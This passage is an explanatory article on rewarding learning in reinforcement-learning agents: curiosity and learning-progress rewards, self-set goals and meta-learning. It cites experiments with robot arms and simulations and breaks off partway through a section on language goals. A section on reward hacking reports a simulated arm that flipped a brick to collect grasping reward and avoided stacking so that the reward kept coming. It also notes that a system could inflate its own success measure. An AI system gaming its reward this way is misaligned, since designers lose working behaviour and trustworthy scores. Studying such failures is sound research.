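# Meta-learning and self-set goals in artificial agents: can a system be rewarded for learning itself?

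## Reward, learning and goals: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. In most such systems a designer picks the task and writes the rule that turns results into reward, such as a point for each game won or question answered correctly. Since the early 1990s some researchers have instead built agents that earn reward for getting better at predicting their surroundings, agents that pick their own goals, and agents that practise on many tasks so that they can learn new ones quickly, which is called meta-learning. By 2025 researchers had applied the same ideas to language models that write their own exercises and train on them.

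Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a machine can be described as motivated to learn, because reinforcement learning theory doesn't specify where the reward comes from. A designer can therefore compute it from anything, including the agent's own learning. This means "rewarded for learning" has at least three meanings, which would give the same robot very different rewards for the same behavior.

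### One arm and two blocks

Suppose a designer wants a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. The state is the information the arm has about its situation at a given moment, such as its joint angles and the positions of the blocks. An action is what the arm does next, such as sending certain voltages to its motors. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, and learning means changing that rule. The reward is 1 when the red block comes to rest on the blue one, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. This is a task reward, a number measuring results on a task that someone outside the agent chose. Many papers call it extrinsic reward.

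Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states the hypothesis on which the field rests, that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward. Stacking the blocks takes many steps, so the arm needs a way to weigh later rewards against sooner ones. It uses a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. With γ at 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps counts for about a third as much. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the arm can expect from that state onward under its current policy. Holding the red block over the blue one therefore has a higher value than leaving the red block on the floor, although neither state gives a reward at that moment.

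The arm has to estimate these values, and it corrects its estimates by the prediction error, which is the reward it received minus the reward it expected. Suppose half of its releases from the hovering position have ended in a stack, so that it values the position at 0.5. It lets go. If the block stays, the error is +0.5, and the release becomes more likely next time; if the block falls, the error is −0.5. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the standard general form:

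$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the estimated value of the state the arm was in, and V(s′) is that of the state it reached. Because the error includes V(s′), learning can spread backwards from the stack to the steps before it. Suppose "gripped, still on the table" has an estimated value of 0.3, and a lift brings the arm to the hovering position, which has a value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3, or +0.15, so the lift gains strength although no reward has arrived.

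### What reward drives and what it pays for

Prediction errors change the arm's policy, but they do not enter its score. Compare two arms over a day of 200 attempts. One is already as good as it will ever be, and stacks the blocks in 80 of its first 100 attempts and 80 of its second 100. The other improves quickly, from 60 stacks in its first 100 attempts to 100 in its second. Both score 160, so the second arm gets no extra reward for learning, even though reward drove its learning all day.

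Tomorrow the improver will earn 200 and the expert 160 again. An agent that maximises reward over a long enough run therefore gains from learning, through the stacks it builds later. But this indirect reward may never come. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. When they gave reward only for a finished stack and began each attempt with both bricks on the table, the arm never learned the task, because random movements hardly ever produce a stack, and without a stack the arm had no reward to learn from. The same reward was enough once they started attempts at points along a known solution.

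### Pay for improvement

Researchers often meet the shortage of task reward with an intrinsic reward, one that they compute from the agent's own predictions, knowledge or skill. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a useful restriction: the computation may use only what the agent observes in its lifetime, and no hidden facts about the environment. The usual recipe, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives it, adds the two rewards together,

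$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

where the first term is the task reward, the second the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Intrinsic rewards typically shift as the agent learns, a feature that *VendiRL* (2025) traces to their dependence on the agent's own changing parameters. The same push of the same block may earn something on Monday and nothing on Friday.

Agents can earn many intrinsic rewards without learning. A designer can reward the arm whenever a block lands somewhere it did not predict, or whenever it reaches an arrangement of blocks it has not seen before, whether or not its predictions improve afterwards. Rewarding learning in the strict sense requires measuring learning progress, which is the change in an agent's error or success rate over time on some activity. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this type in the early 1990s. In *Intrinsically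 Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis identify its crucial feature as rewarding the agent for improving its predictions rather than for making correct ones.

Now suppose the two arms are rewarded for the change in their stacking success between morning and afternoon. The improver, which went from 60% to 100%, receives 0.4, and the expert receives 0. A designer more interested in knowledge than in skill could instead reward each arm for getting better at predicting where blocks come to rest. An arm whose average error shrank from six centimetres to two would then be rewarded even if it had stacked nothing. The following day, neither arm is rewarded for stacking, because the expert is stuck and the improver already succeeds every time. A reward for improvement falls to zero once an arm has mastered a task or cannot get better at it.

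### Pay for reaching self-set goals

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a compact representation of what the agent is to bring about, paired with a function that measures whether, or how nearly, it has done so. In a block-stacking task, the representation can be a list of target positions, and the function can check whether every block is close enough to its target. The simulated stacking tasks in *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) work this way, with a reward of −1 at each step until all blocks are in place and 0 from then on. The experimenters supplied the targets in those tasks. A self-set goal is one that the agent generates or selects itself, together with the function that measures it.

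Colas and colleagues use the word autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for an agent that generates, selects and pursues its own goals. An autotelic arm looks at the table, picks a goal from those it can represent, acts, checks the outcome against that goal's test, and gives itself the reward. Then it updates its policy and perhaps how it chooses goals. In the simplest designs, a person writes the goals and their tests, and the arm only picks among them. In more ambitious designs, the arm also learns how to represent goals and how to recognise when it has reached them.

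Suppose an arm receives a reward of 1 for each goal it reaches. If both arms choose stacking as their goal every time, each receives 160, the same as under the task reward. But either could instead have chosen to nudge the red block slightly to the left, which it never fails to do, and received 200 while learning nothing. Gershman makes the general point that an agent that picks goals for their value alone will keep returning to the nearest one it can achieve. Rewarding an agent for reaching its own goals therefore leads to learning only if something else steers it towards goals it cannot yet reliably reach. Several systems use learning progress for this, so one agent may be rewarded both for improving and for reaching its own goals.

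### Pay for later results

A designer can also give no reward for practice itself and reward only what the practice makes possible. This is the usual arrangement in meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales et al., 2020) describes two algorithms, one inside the other. The inner loop learns a particular task, here how to stack one pair of blocks. The outer loop works across many pairs, including light, heavy and slippery ones, and changes the learner so that the inner loop learns better. It may change the parameters the arm starts with on each new pair, or the rule the arm uses to update them.

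In Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the objective of the outer loop contains task rewards and nothing else. Slightly simplified, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_{K+1} + \dots + G_{H}\,\right]$$

where θ stands for everything the outer loop can adjust, G for the discounted task reward from one attempt, and H for the number of attempts the agent gets at each task. The average runs over tasks from some family. The first K attempts are free: the agent may do as it likes in them, and their results do not count.

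Neither arm is now rewarded for the day's 160 stacks. Instead, the designer gives each arm a new, heavier pair of blocks and ten attempts, the first five of which are free, meaning they don't count toward its reward. The improver uses a free attempt to lift the red block slightly and set it down again, which reveals the block's weight. It then stacks the blocks in all five attempts that count. The expert repeats the movement that suited the old blocks and manages two stacks. Over many pairs of blocks, the outer loop strengthens whatever made the improver test before it stacked, even though no one wrote a reward for testing. The number of free attempts, K, affects how an agent explores. Beck and colleagues note that free attempts encourage more risk-taking, whereas with K at zero every dropped block reduces the agent's reward.

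Meta-learning is a way of training that does not by itself determine what the outer loop rewards. Hospedales and colleagues list learning speed among the possible outer objectives, and rewarding it would be close to rewarding improvement. Researchers who let a system learn its own measure of success mostly still tie the outer loop to task results. According to Gershman, they do so because the system could otherwise make the measure meaningless, for instance by giving every output the highest reward. The two loops have since been applied well beyond robots, for example to agents built on language models in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025).

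### One agent that sets the work for another

Some recent systems split the learner into a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model fills both roles, writing small programming problems and then trying to solve them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. The reward is 0 if the rate is 0 or 1, and 1 minus the rate otherwise. In the example of the table with the blocks, a proposer that sets the task of building a three-block tower gets 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two tries out of eight, 0.25 if it succeeds in six, and 0 if it always or never succeeds.

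Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward as a measure of how much the model should improve by training on the task. However, the formula contains only the solve rate, with no test of the solver before and after training. It is therefore a difficulty reward, which rewards tasks at a certain level of difficulty because the solver is expected to learn from them. A measured-improvement reward would reward the proposer for the solver's actual gain on a fixed set of problems after training on the proposed tasks.

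### Reward hacking

Popov and colleagues got their arm to learn stacking by adding rewards for the steps leading up to it. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for raising the brick at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 for stacking it. They took that height to mean that the arm was holding the brick. But in one early version, the height was measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm got the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. In another version, the arm never stacked the brick because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

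This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what it was meant to encourage. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for the same thing, and their first example is the flipped brick. They attribute the problem to how the task was specified and find no flaw in the learning algorithm. They also expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, since a stronger learner can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

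Sutton and Barto recommend rewarding an agent for what you want it to achieve, not for the steps towards it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. The same advice applies to rewarding learning. If the designer wants blocks stacked, improvement is only a step towards that goal, and a robot arm rewarded for improvement might keep getting better at predicting how blocks roll off the table instead of stacking them. Improvement is much closer to the goal when the designer wants a machine that can take up whatever task comes next.

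Researchers hold four views on this choice. Some would reward agents for learning progress, some would have agents set their own goals, some would reward learning only through later task results, and others oppose open-ended, self-directed objectives of any kind on safety grounds. They disagree about whether a reward for learning differs in kind from an ordinary one, and whether designers can measure improvement and reward it directly or must use task difficulty as a proxy. They also disagree about how easily an agent can collect such a reward without learning anything useful, and whether a self-directed agent will end up pursuing goals its designers did not choose.

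## The case for rewarding learning progress

Researchers who would reward learning progress mostly follow either Schmidhuber's work from the early 1990s or the version Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed for robots in the 2000s. Oudeyer notes in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) that the idea also arose independently as an explanation of curiosity in people and other animals. Both lines of AI research aim for an agent that keeps finding things to learn without being given a task, and both start from the failure of a simpler method, which rewards the agent for being wrong.

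### Why reward for prediction error fails

An agent with this simpler reward trains a model to predict what the agent will observe after each action, and the reward is the size of the model's error. Schmidhuber's first curious agents, from 1990, worked this way. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he wrote that they relied on the optimistic assumption that a predictor improves wherever its error is high.

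In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for prediction error, without showing them the game score. One version still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, for instance, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the agent knocks more of them out, so an agent that seeks surprises also scores points.

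A reward for prediction error fails where error stays high. The standard example is a television showing static. The agent can never predict the next image, so it can collect reward in front of the screen forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and Burda and colleagues tested it in a virtual maze of nine rooms, with the agent in the first room and a reward of 1 in the last. Agents with only this task reward never found the goal. When the researchers added a reward for prediction error, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. Then the researchers put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

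One possible fix is to compute the error only on the features of an observation that the agent can affect. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that this fails once the agent holds the remote control, because its own actions then cause the static. The trap doesn't require true randomness either. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, imagine a robot that keeps running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and the wall.

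Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, state the problem as an equation. If the reward is surprise, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that an ideal predictor gave to what happened, then its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{surprise}] = I(s;\theta \mid h) + H(s \mid h,\theta)$$

Here s is the next observation, h is the history so far, and θ stands for the unknown facts that govern the environment. The first term is the information that the observation provides about those facts, which falls to zero as the agent learns them. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew them all. An agent that has learned all these facts therefore still earns reward, but only from this randomness.

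### Four activities

Suppose the robot arm from the earlier examples can practise four activities, each of which involves predicting what will happen. The figures below are its prediction errors before and after an hour of practice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Activity | Error before | Error after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered: moving the empty gripper | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Noise: watching a screen of static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
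| Too hard: knocking over a heap of forty blocks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Learnable: pushing a single block | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

When the arm is rewarded for error, it chooses the heap, where it gets a reward of 0.90 every hour but learns nothing. Rewarding progress instead leads it to choose the single block, the only activity that then gives any reward.

The error reward still fails without the heap. The arm now begins with the single block, where its error is 0.60, but after an hour that error has fallen to 0.45 and the static gives a higher reward. The arm then leaves the block half learned and never returns to it. Under the progress reward, the arm stays with the block until its error stops falling. It must try each activity first, though, because a single measurement of error cannot distinguish the learnable activity from the other three.

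### Compression progress

Schmidhuber measures progress in bits. A model that predicts well can also compress, because an efficient code uses few bits for events that the model considers likely. An event with a predicted probability of one half takes one bit to record, and an event with a predicted probability of one eighth takes three. When the model improves, it needs fewer bits for the same record of events, and the agent's reward is the number of bits saved:

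$$\text{reward} = B_{\text{old}}(h) - B_{\text{new}}(h)$$

In this formula, h is the record of everything the agent has done and observed so far, and B is the number of bits the model needs to encode that record, measured before and after an update. Suppose the arm has recorded 1,000 pushes of a block. The old model needs three bits for each push, or 3,000 in all, and the updated model needs two bits for each, or 2,000 in all. The reward is the difference, 1,000.

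Schmidhuber insists that both terms use the same history. Suppose instead that each model were scored on whatever history existed at the time, and that the arm made 600 more pushes before the update. The new model would then need 3,200 bits for 1,600 pushes, and the arm would lose 200 even though its model had improved. Scoring each model only on its latest observations causes the opposite mistake. If the arm spent the morning on the heap and the afternoon moving its empty gripper, its error would fall sharply and it would receive a large reward, although its model had not changed.

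An agent rewarded for improving its compression of what it observes soon stops earning reward in a dark room, because it already compresses its observations almost perfectly. It also earns nothing from white noise, which it can never compress. What counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a statistical predictor, but a short program generates them, so only an agent able to find such programs could earn reward from them.

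Schmidhuber would build curiosity into an agent from the start, because real machines have limited computing power and task rewards are often rare. He grants that a sufficiently general learner would discover for itself whether curiosity helped it earn those rewards. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent solve later tasks, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

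His scheme also takes a lot of computation. The agent has to run both the old and the new model over its whole history, which may take many steps, so the reward can arrive long after the action that earned it. In 2008 he still listed measuring progress accurately and with little computation as work to be done.

### Progress by region

Oudeyer and colleagues' method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares an agent's recent errors with its earlier errors in similar situations, which avoids replaying the whole history. The method has to determine which situations are similar, because a robot does not initially know that gripping an object and watching someone walk past are different activities.

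The robot stores each experience as numbers recording what it sensed, what it did, and what it sensed next. At first all experiences belong to one region. When a region holds more than about 250 experiences, the method splits it in two at a value of one sensor or motor setting, chosen to make the outcomes within each half as uniform as possible. Each half splits the same way when it fills up.

Every region has its own predictor, which learns only from experiences in that region, and its own list of past errors. Whenever the robot acts, it adds the new squared error to the list of the region it was in. Progress in region n is the drop in the smoothed error,

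$$L_n(t) = \bar{e}_n(t-\tau) - \bar{e}_n(t)$$

where t counts experiences in that region, however much time the robot spent elsewhere in between. Each average covers roughly the last 25 errors, and τ is typically 15. To choose its next action, the robot lists some candidates, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has the highest recent progress. Now and then it acts at random, which gives it a chance to notice progress somewhere new.

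In a first test, a simulated two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to sounds. Sounds in one range of frequencies made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance between them was easy to predict. A second range made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. A third made the toy move at random. The robot tried all three kinds of sound for about 250 actions, concentrated on the easy ones, and then moved on to those that made the toy stand still. It rarely made the toy move at random. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the distance to the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted randomly. It also did better than a robot that sought out the situations where its prediction errors were largest.

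The researchers then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. It could turn its head, bite and bash, and it could sense an object in view, something in its mouth, or something swinging in front of it. No one rewarded it for biting or bashing anything. In the run they describe in detail, it began by acting at random, then spent a while just moving its head. Next it bit and bashed in all directions, mostly at empty air. After a period of looking around one of the toys, it began to bite the toy it could bite, and finally to bash the one it could bash.

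Each run took most of a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a simulation from them, and ran the simulation 200 times. The robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy in every run, and of repeatedly bashing the right toy in 78% of runs. The full progression, from looking to untargeted biting and bashing and then to targeted biting and bashing, appeared in 34%.

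The robot chose the order itself, but the experimenters had made its world easy to learn. They supplied the biting and bashing movements ready-made, and they waited after each action until the toys had come to rest, so that nothing the robot did affected its next attempt. According to Oudeyer, later robots with similar mechanisms learned to move in several ways, handled flexible objects and discovered how to use tools.

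### Learning progress monitoring

Dividing experience into regions is harder when each observation is an image of many thousands of pixels. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Zhibo Hou, Zhiyu An and Wan Du replace the regions with a second neural network. The first network, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation and updates at regular intervals. The second, the error model, learns from a queue of recent errors how large an error the dynamics model would have made before its latest update. The reward is the difference:

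$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

Here g is the error model's estimate for the current observation and action, and ε is the actual error of the updated dynamics model. Both are logarithms of the mean squared error, so the reward measures proportional improvement. If the errors in the four-activity example are mean squared errors, a drop from 0.60 to 0.45 earns about 0.29, the same as a drop from 0.04 to 0.03.

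Hou and colleagues prove that if the program simply compared its dynamics model with a copy of one earlier version, instead of using an error model, the result could be negative even when the agent had gained information. When the comparison uses the expected earlier error instead, the reward is always at least proportional to the information gained, and the two reach zero together. The proof assumes a simple form of random noise, so the case for using this reward in noisier, more complicated worlds depends on experiments.

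Experiments in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit compared rewarding learning progress with other intrinsic rewards, without any task reward. When the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels, the agent rewarded for progress visited the most places, 1,434 on average. It also led, with 1,340, when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better.

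The pattern was sharper in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited, first without and then with an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
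| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Prediction error on features the agent affects | 90.9% | 12.8% |

With noise added, prediction error went from one of the best rewards to the worst. Learning progress lost the least, but its lead over disagreement under noise is uncertain because each method had only five runs and the progress results varied widely. On Atari games with and without noise, the progress reward gave the highest score in four of six cases. In Space Invaders, its score fell by 3.9% when noise was added, while the method that had done best without noise lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare, the progress reward began to score within 20 million steps, whereas rival methods took at least 40 million to reach comparable scores.

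These results suggest that rewarding learning progress somewhat reduces exploration in clean environments but helps in noisy ones, so its usefulness depends on how common noisy TVs are. Burda and colleagues built their own noisy TV because they had not seen the problem in any of their games. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested 24 intrinsic rewards in one learning system and found that plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools. A designer may have little reason to prefer learning progress for an agent in a clean simulation, but has more reason to prefer it for a robot with imperfect sensors in a house with a television.

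### A small difference between noisy numbers

An agent might manufacture progress by forgetting and relearning, or by inventing puzzles for itself to solve. Even if it does neither, its progress is hard to measure, because progress is a small difference between two noisy estimates. Suppose the arm's error on a single attempt typically strays from its average by 0.30. If the arm makes ten attempts before practice and ten after, chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 0.13, nearly as much as the 0.15 it gained on the learnable activity. With a hundred attempts before and a hundred after, the shift falls to about 0.04, but by then the arm may be close to mastery and improving by less than that. And an agent that picks the highest measured progress out of many activities will often pick one whose measurement was inflated by chance.

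Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, show how badly rewarding prediction error can go. Their agent moved around a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in the left half had fixed patterns that the agent could learn, while those in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the learnable half. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended at 7.11, no better than an untrained model, because it had moved into the random half and stayed there. An agent rewarded for the drop in error after a single update ended at 2.94, but one that wandered at random with no reward reached 2.35. Bhaskara and Wang point out that wandering works unusually well on an open grid, and it would do worse in a maze.

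The problem arises partly because this reward tests the updated model on the observation it has just trained on. Updating the model towards a random pattern reduces its error on that pattern but doesn't help it predict the next one, so the agent still gets some reward for watching noise. Schmidhuber's rule of scoring both the old and updated models on the whole history guards against this, because a model that moves towards one random pattern moves away from others it has already seen.

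Oudeyer and colleagues had raised the same objection to single before-and-after comparisons in 2007, and smoothed their error lists for that reason. With smoothing, however, the robot needs dozens of experiences in a region before it can recognise progress there. Hou and colleagues address the objection with an error model that pools what the agent has learned about errors across similar situations, but this steadies only the earlier of the two errors.

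Bhaskara and Wang go further and stop measuring each small step. They start from the total improvement that an agent achieves on everything it has visited. Suppose its error on one push falls from 0.60 to 0.45, then to 0.30, and ends at 0.05. The separate improvements are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 0.55, and that is simply the first error minus the last. The intermediate errors cancel, so the agent can receive the whole amount at once if it can estimate where the error will end up:

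$$r_t = e_t - \hat{e}_{\infty}$$

A small network, the critic, learns to estimate this final error for each situation. Its task is easier than the main model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict. In the experiment, its estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half and finished with an error of 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent given every cell's noise level in advance.

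This reward is 0 for the first three activities and 0.55 for the single block, if the arm's error there would end at 0.05. The signal is much larger than 0.15 and easier to tell from chance. However, it rewards the improvement that the critic expects, whether or not the agent achieves it. It also depends on a good estimate of the final error, and Bhaskara and Wang have tested it only on their grid.

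Computation remains a problem for any reward that requires repeatedly training a model as the agent explores. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid this by using sequence models that adapt to new observations without retraining, as large language models do with examples in a prompt. They proved that for environments in general, no reward built from a finite number of such a model's predictions gives an unbiased measure of the information gained. Schmidhuber's measure has a more basic problem, because it depends on how well the model would predict an observation it has already seen, which such a model has no general way to determine. When the result of each action doesn't depend on what came before, as in a series of separate laboratory experiments, rewards based on these models' predictions do approach the true information gain as the series gets longer.

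## The case for agents that set their own goals

A robot arm can get better at prediction without learning to build anything, so Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others apply the idea of learning progress to the outcomes an agent can produce. Colas and colleagues want agents that keep acquiring skills without being given a list of tasks, and they argue that such agents have to invent their goals as well as reach them. They take children as their model, because children make up their own problems and judge for themselves whether they have solved them.

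Another reason for agents to set their own goals is that the first success at a hard task often depends on a skill that looks unrelated to it (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017, *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*). A robot arm has to pick up a stick before it can use it to drag in a distant block, but if the arm is rewarded only for moving the block, it gets no reward for picking up the stick. An agent that sets itself goals for every object it can see will practise with the stick anyway.

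Neither argument depends on a particular later task. Colas and colleagues accept performance on later tasks as one way to evaluate an autotelic agent, but they do not make it the objective. They expect that people will have to evaluate such agents partly by exploring what each one can do.

### The parts of an autotelic agent

Suppose the arm's goal is to move the red block to a particular place. The goal's representation can be a pair of numbers, z, for that place, and its test computes a reward from the state of the table, s:

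$$R(s \mid z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s), z) < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here φ extracts the features the goal concerns (in this case the red block's position), D is a distance, and ε is the tolerance, perhaps two centimetres. Each value of z gives a new goal with its own reward function, so a designer can supply thousands of goals by writing this one formula. Other systems represent a goal as a sentence, such as "grow any blue object", and use a classifier to decide whether the sentence is now true.

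The generator determines which values of z count as goals. In the simplest designs, it accepts any point within the gripper's reach. More complex designs train a model on the agent's past observations and use it to generate similar ones. The selector then picks one of these goals to practise next.

The policy takes both the state and the goal as inputs, so a single network can handle every goal. Practice at pushing the block ten centimetres to the left also improves the arm's attempts to push it eleven. The agent stores its attempts so that it can learn from them again.

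### Relabelling

Suppose the arm tries 100 times to push the red block to a mark 30 centimetres away. The block moves every time but never reaches the mark, so the reward is always 0 and the policy has nothing to learn from. Relabelling makes these attempts useful by changing the goal afterwards. If the block stopped 18 centimetres to the left, the agent treats that spot as the goal, applies the test for that goal, and records a reward of 1. It now has 100 successful examples of pushing a block to a known place. Some of those places are nearer the mark than others, and because the policy takes the goal as an input, learning to reach them can help it reach the mark.

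This works because the agent itself has the test for success and can run it on any stored attempt, for any goal. A conventional agent receives its reward from outside and can't work out what the reward would have been under a different goal. According to Colas and colleagues, relabelling greatly reduces the experience that agents with many goals need, and this accounts for much of the recent interest in such agents. But relabelling can't supply experience the agent never had. If the gripper never touches the block, the relabelled attempts can only teach the agent to leave the block where it was.

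### Reward for reaching a goal and reward for choosing it

Two rewards are easy to confuse in an autotelic agent. One measures how well the agent reached its goal, and the other measures how much it gained from practising that goal. Forestier and colleagues compute them separately. Their score for reaching a goal g is the negative distance between the outcome and the target, written f. The reward for having chosen the goal is

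$$r = f_g(\tau) - f_g(\tau')$$

where τ is the present attempt and τ′ is the agent's earlier attempt at the most similar goal. If the block stopped 12 centimetres from the target last time and 5 centimetres from it today, the score for reaching the goal is −5 and the reward for choosing it is 7. The arm that only ever nudges its block to the left gets a perfect score for reaching its goal and 0 for choosing it.

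The score for reaching a goal guides the policy, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward for choosing a goal guides the selector, which is therefore the only part of the agent rewarded for learning. This separation deals with Gershman's worry about agents that keep returning to easy goals.

Goal selectors can use learning progress or other criteria. Some favour goals at which the agent succeeds about half the time, and others favour goals unlike any it has reached before. Colas and colleagues point out that a goal can have a middling success rate because the environment is partly random, in which case practice will not help. Many selectors use absolute learning progress, which is the size of the change in success rate, whether up or down, so the agent returns to a goal when its success rate on that goal starts to fall.

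### A robot that discovered joysticks

Forestier and colleagues tested these ideas on a humanoid robot whose left arm had four joints and a hook at the end. Two joysticks stood in front of it. The right one controlled a small toy robot, which could push a tennis ball around a sloping arena. The ball's speed controlled a light, and a sound played when the ball touched the edge. To make a sound, the robot had to use its arm to move the right joystick, which moved the toy, which pushed the ball, but nobody gave it the sound or any of these movements as a target.

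The robot tracked 15 objects, counting its hand, the light and the sound, and could set goals for each. Eight were distractors it could not affect, including two more toy robots that moved at random. For each attempt it chose an object, usually one on which it was making progress, and then a random target movement for that object. It looked up the recorded arm movement whose result had come closest to the target and tried a variation of it. In about a fifth of attempts it repeated the recorded movement unchanged, and it used only these attempts to measure its progress.

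The chain of tools determined what the robot could discover and when. Random arm movements touched the left joystick about 2.9% of the time. While practising with the left joystick, the robot hit the right joystick in about 3.3% of attempts. While practising with the right joystick, it moved the toy in 23% of attempts. No other kind of practice was likely to move the toy.

The researchers compared this robot with robots that chose objects at random, followed a hand-written order from the easiest object to the hardest, or set goals only for the ball. They divided the possible results for each object into cells and measured the share of cells each robot reached. The medians were as follows.

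| How the robot chose objects | Left joystick | Right joystick | Ball | Light | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By learning progress | 22% | 18% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| At random | 18% | 11% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| In a hand-written order | 26% | 17% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Only the ball | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The last row is the best evidence for setting many goals. A robot that practised only moving the ball would typically never have moved it. The robots that practised with everything did move the ball, but they reached only about 1% of its possible positions, so they had discovered a chain of tools without mastering it.

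The case for choosing by learning progress is weaker. This method beat random choice for both joysticks, the ball, the light and the sound, but part of its advantage came from avoiding distractors. In a simulation with an arm, two sticks and several toys, agents guided by progress explored 62% of the positions of one stick, compared with 37% for agents that chose objects at random. Without the distractors, both kinds of agent did about equally well.

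Much of the success also came from how the agents varied their movements. In the simulation, the program left a movement unchanged until the target object began to move, and varied only the rest. With this method, an agent practising with a stick moved it in 95% of attempts. When the program varied the whole movement, the arm kept missing the stick and moved it in 7% of attempts.

The researchers also tested whether agents could reach specific goals after training in a Minecraft world, where they had to find a pickaxe, break blocks with it and push a cart along a track. Agents guided by progress reached a median of 11% of 1,000 randomly generated goals for the cart. Agents that chose objects at random reached 9%, and the difference could be due to chance. Agents that had practised only with the cart reached none.

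### Estimating progress on 25,000 goals

The robot needed only 15 estimates of progress, one for each object. An agent that takes goals in ordinary language may have many thousands of goals, with no obvious way to group them. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a text game called Little-Zoo to study this problem. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a list of the objects present. To grow a lion, the agent must water a seed, feed the grown plant to a young herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion. The whole sequence takes at least ten actions. If the scene contains no water, the agent has to work out that the goal is impossible.

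The main experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only about 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. Testing the agent once on every goal would take 25,000 attempts, and the agent would have to repeat the tests as it learned. Keeping a separate record for each goal avoids the tests but provides little evidence about each one, because 500,000 attempts shared evenly come to 20 per goal.

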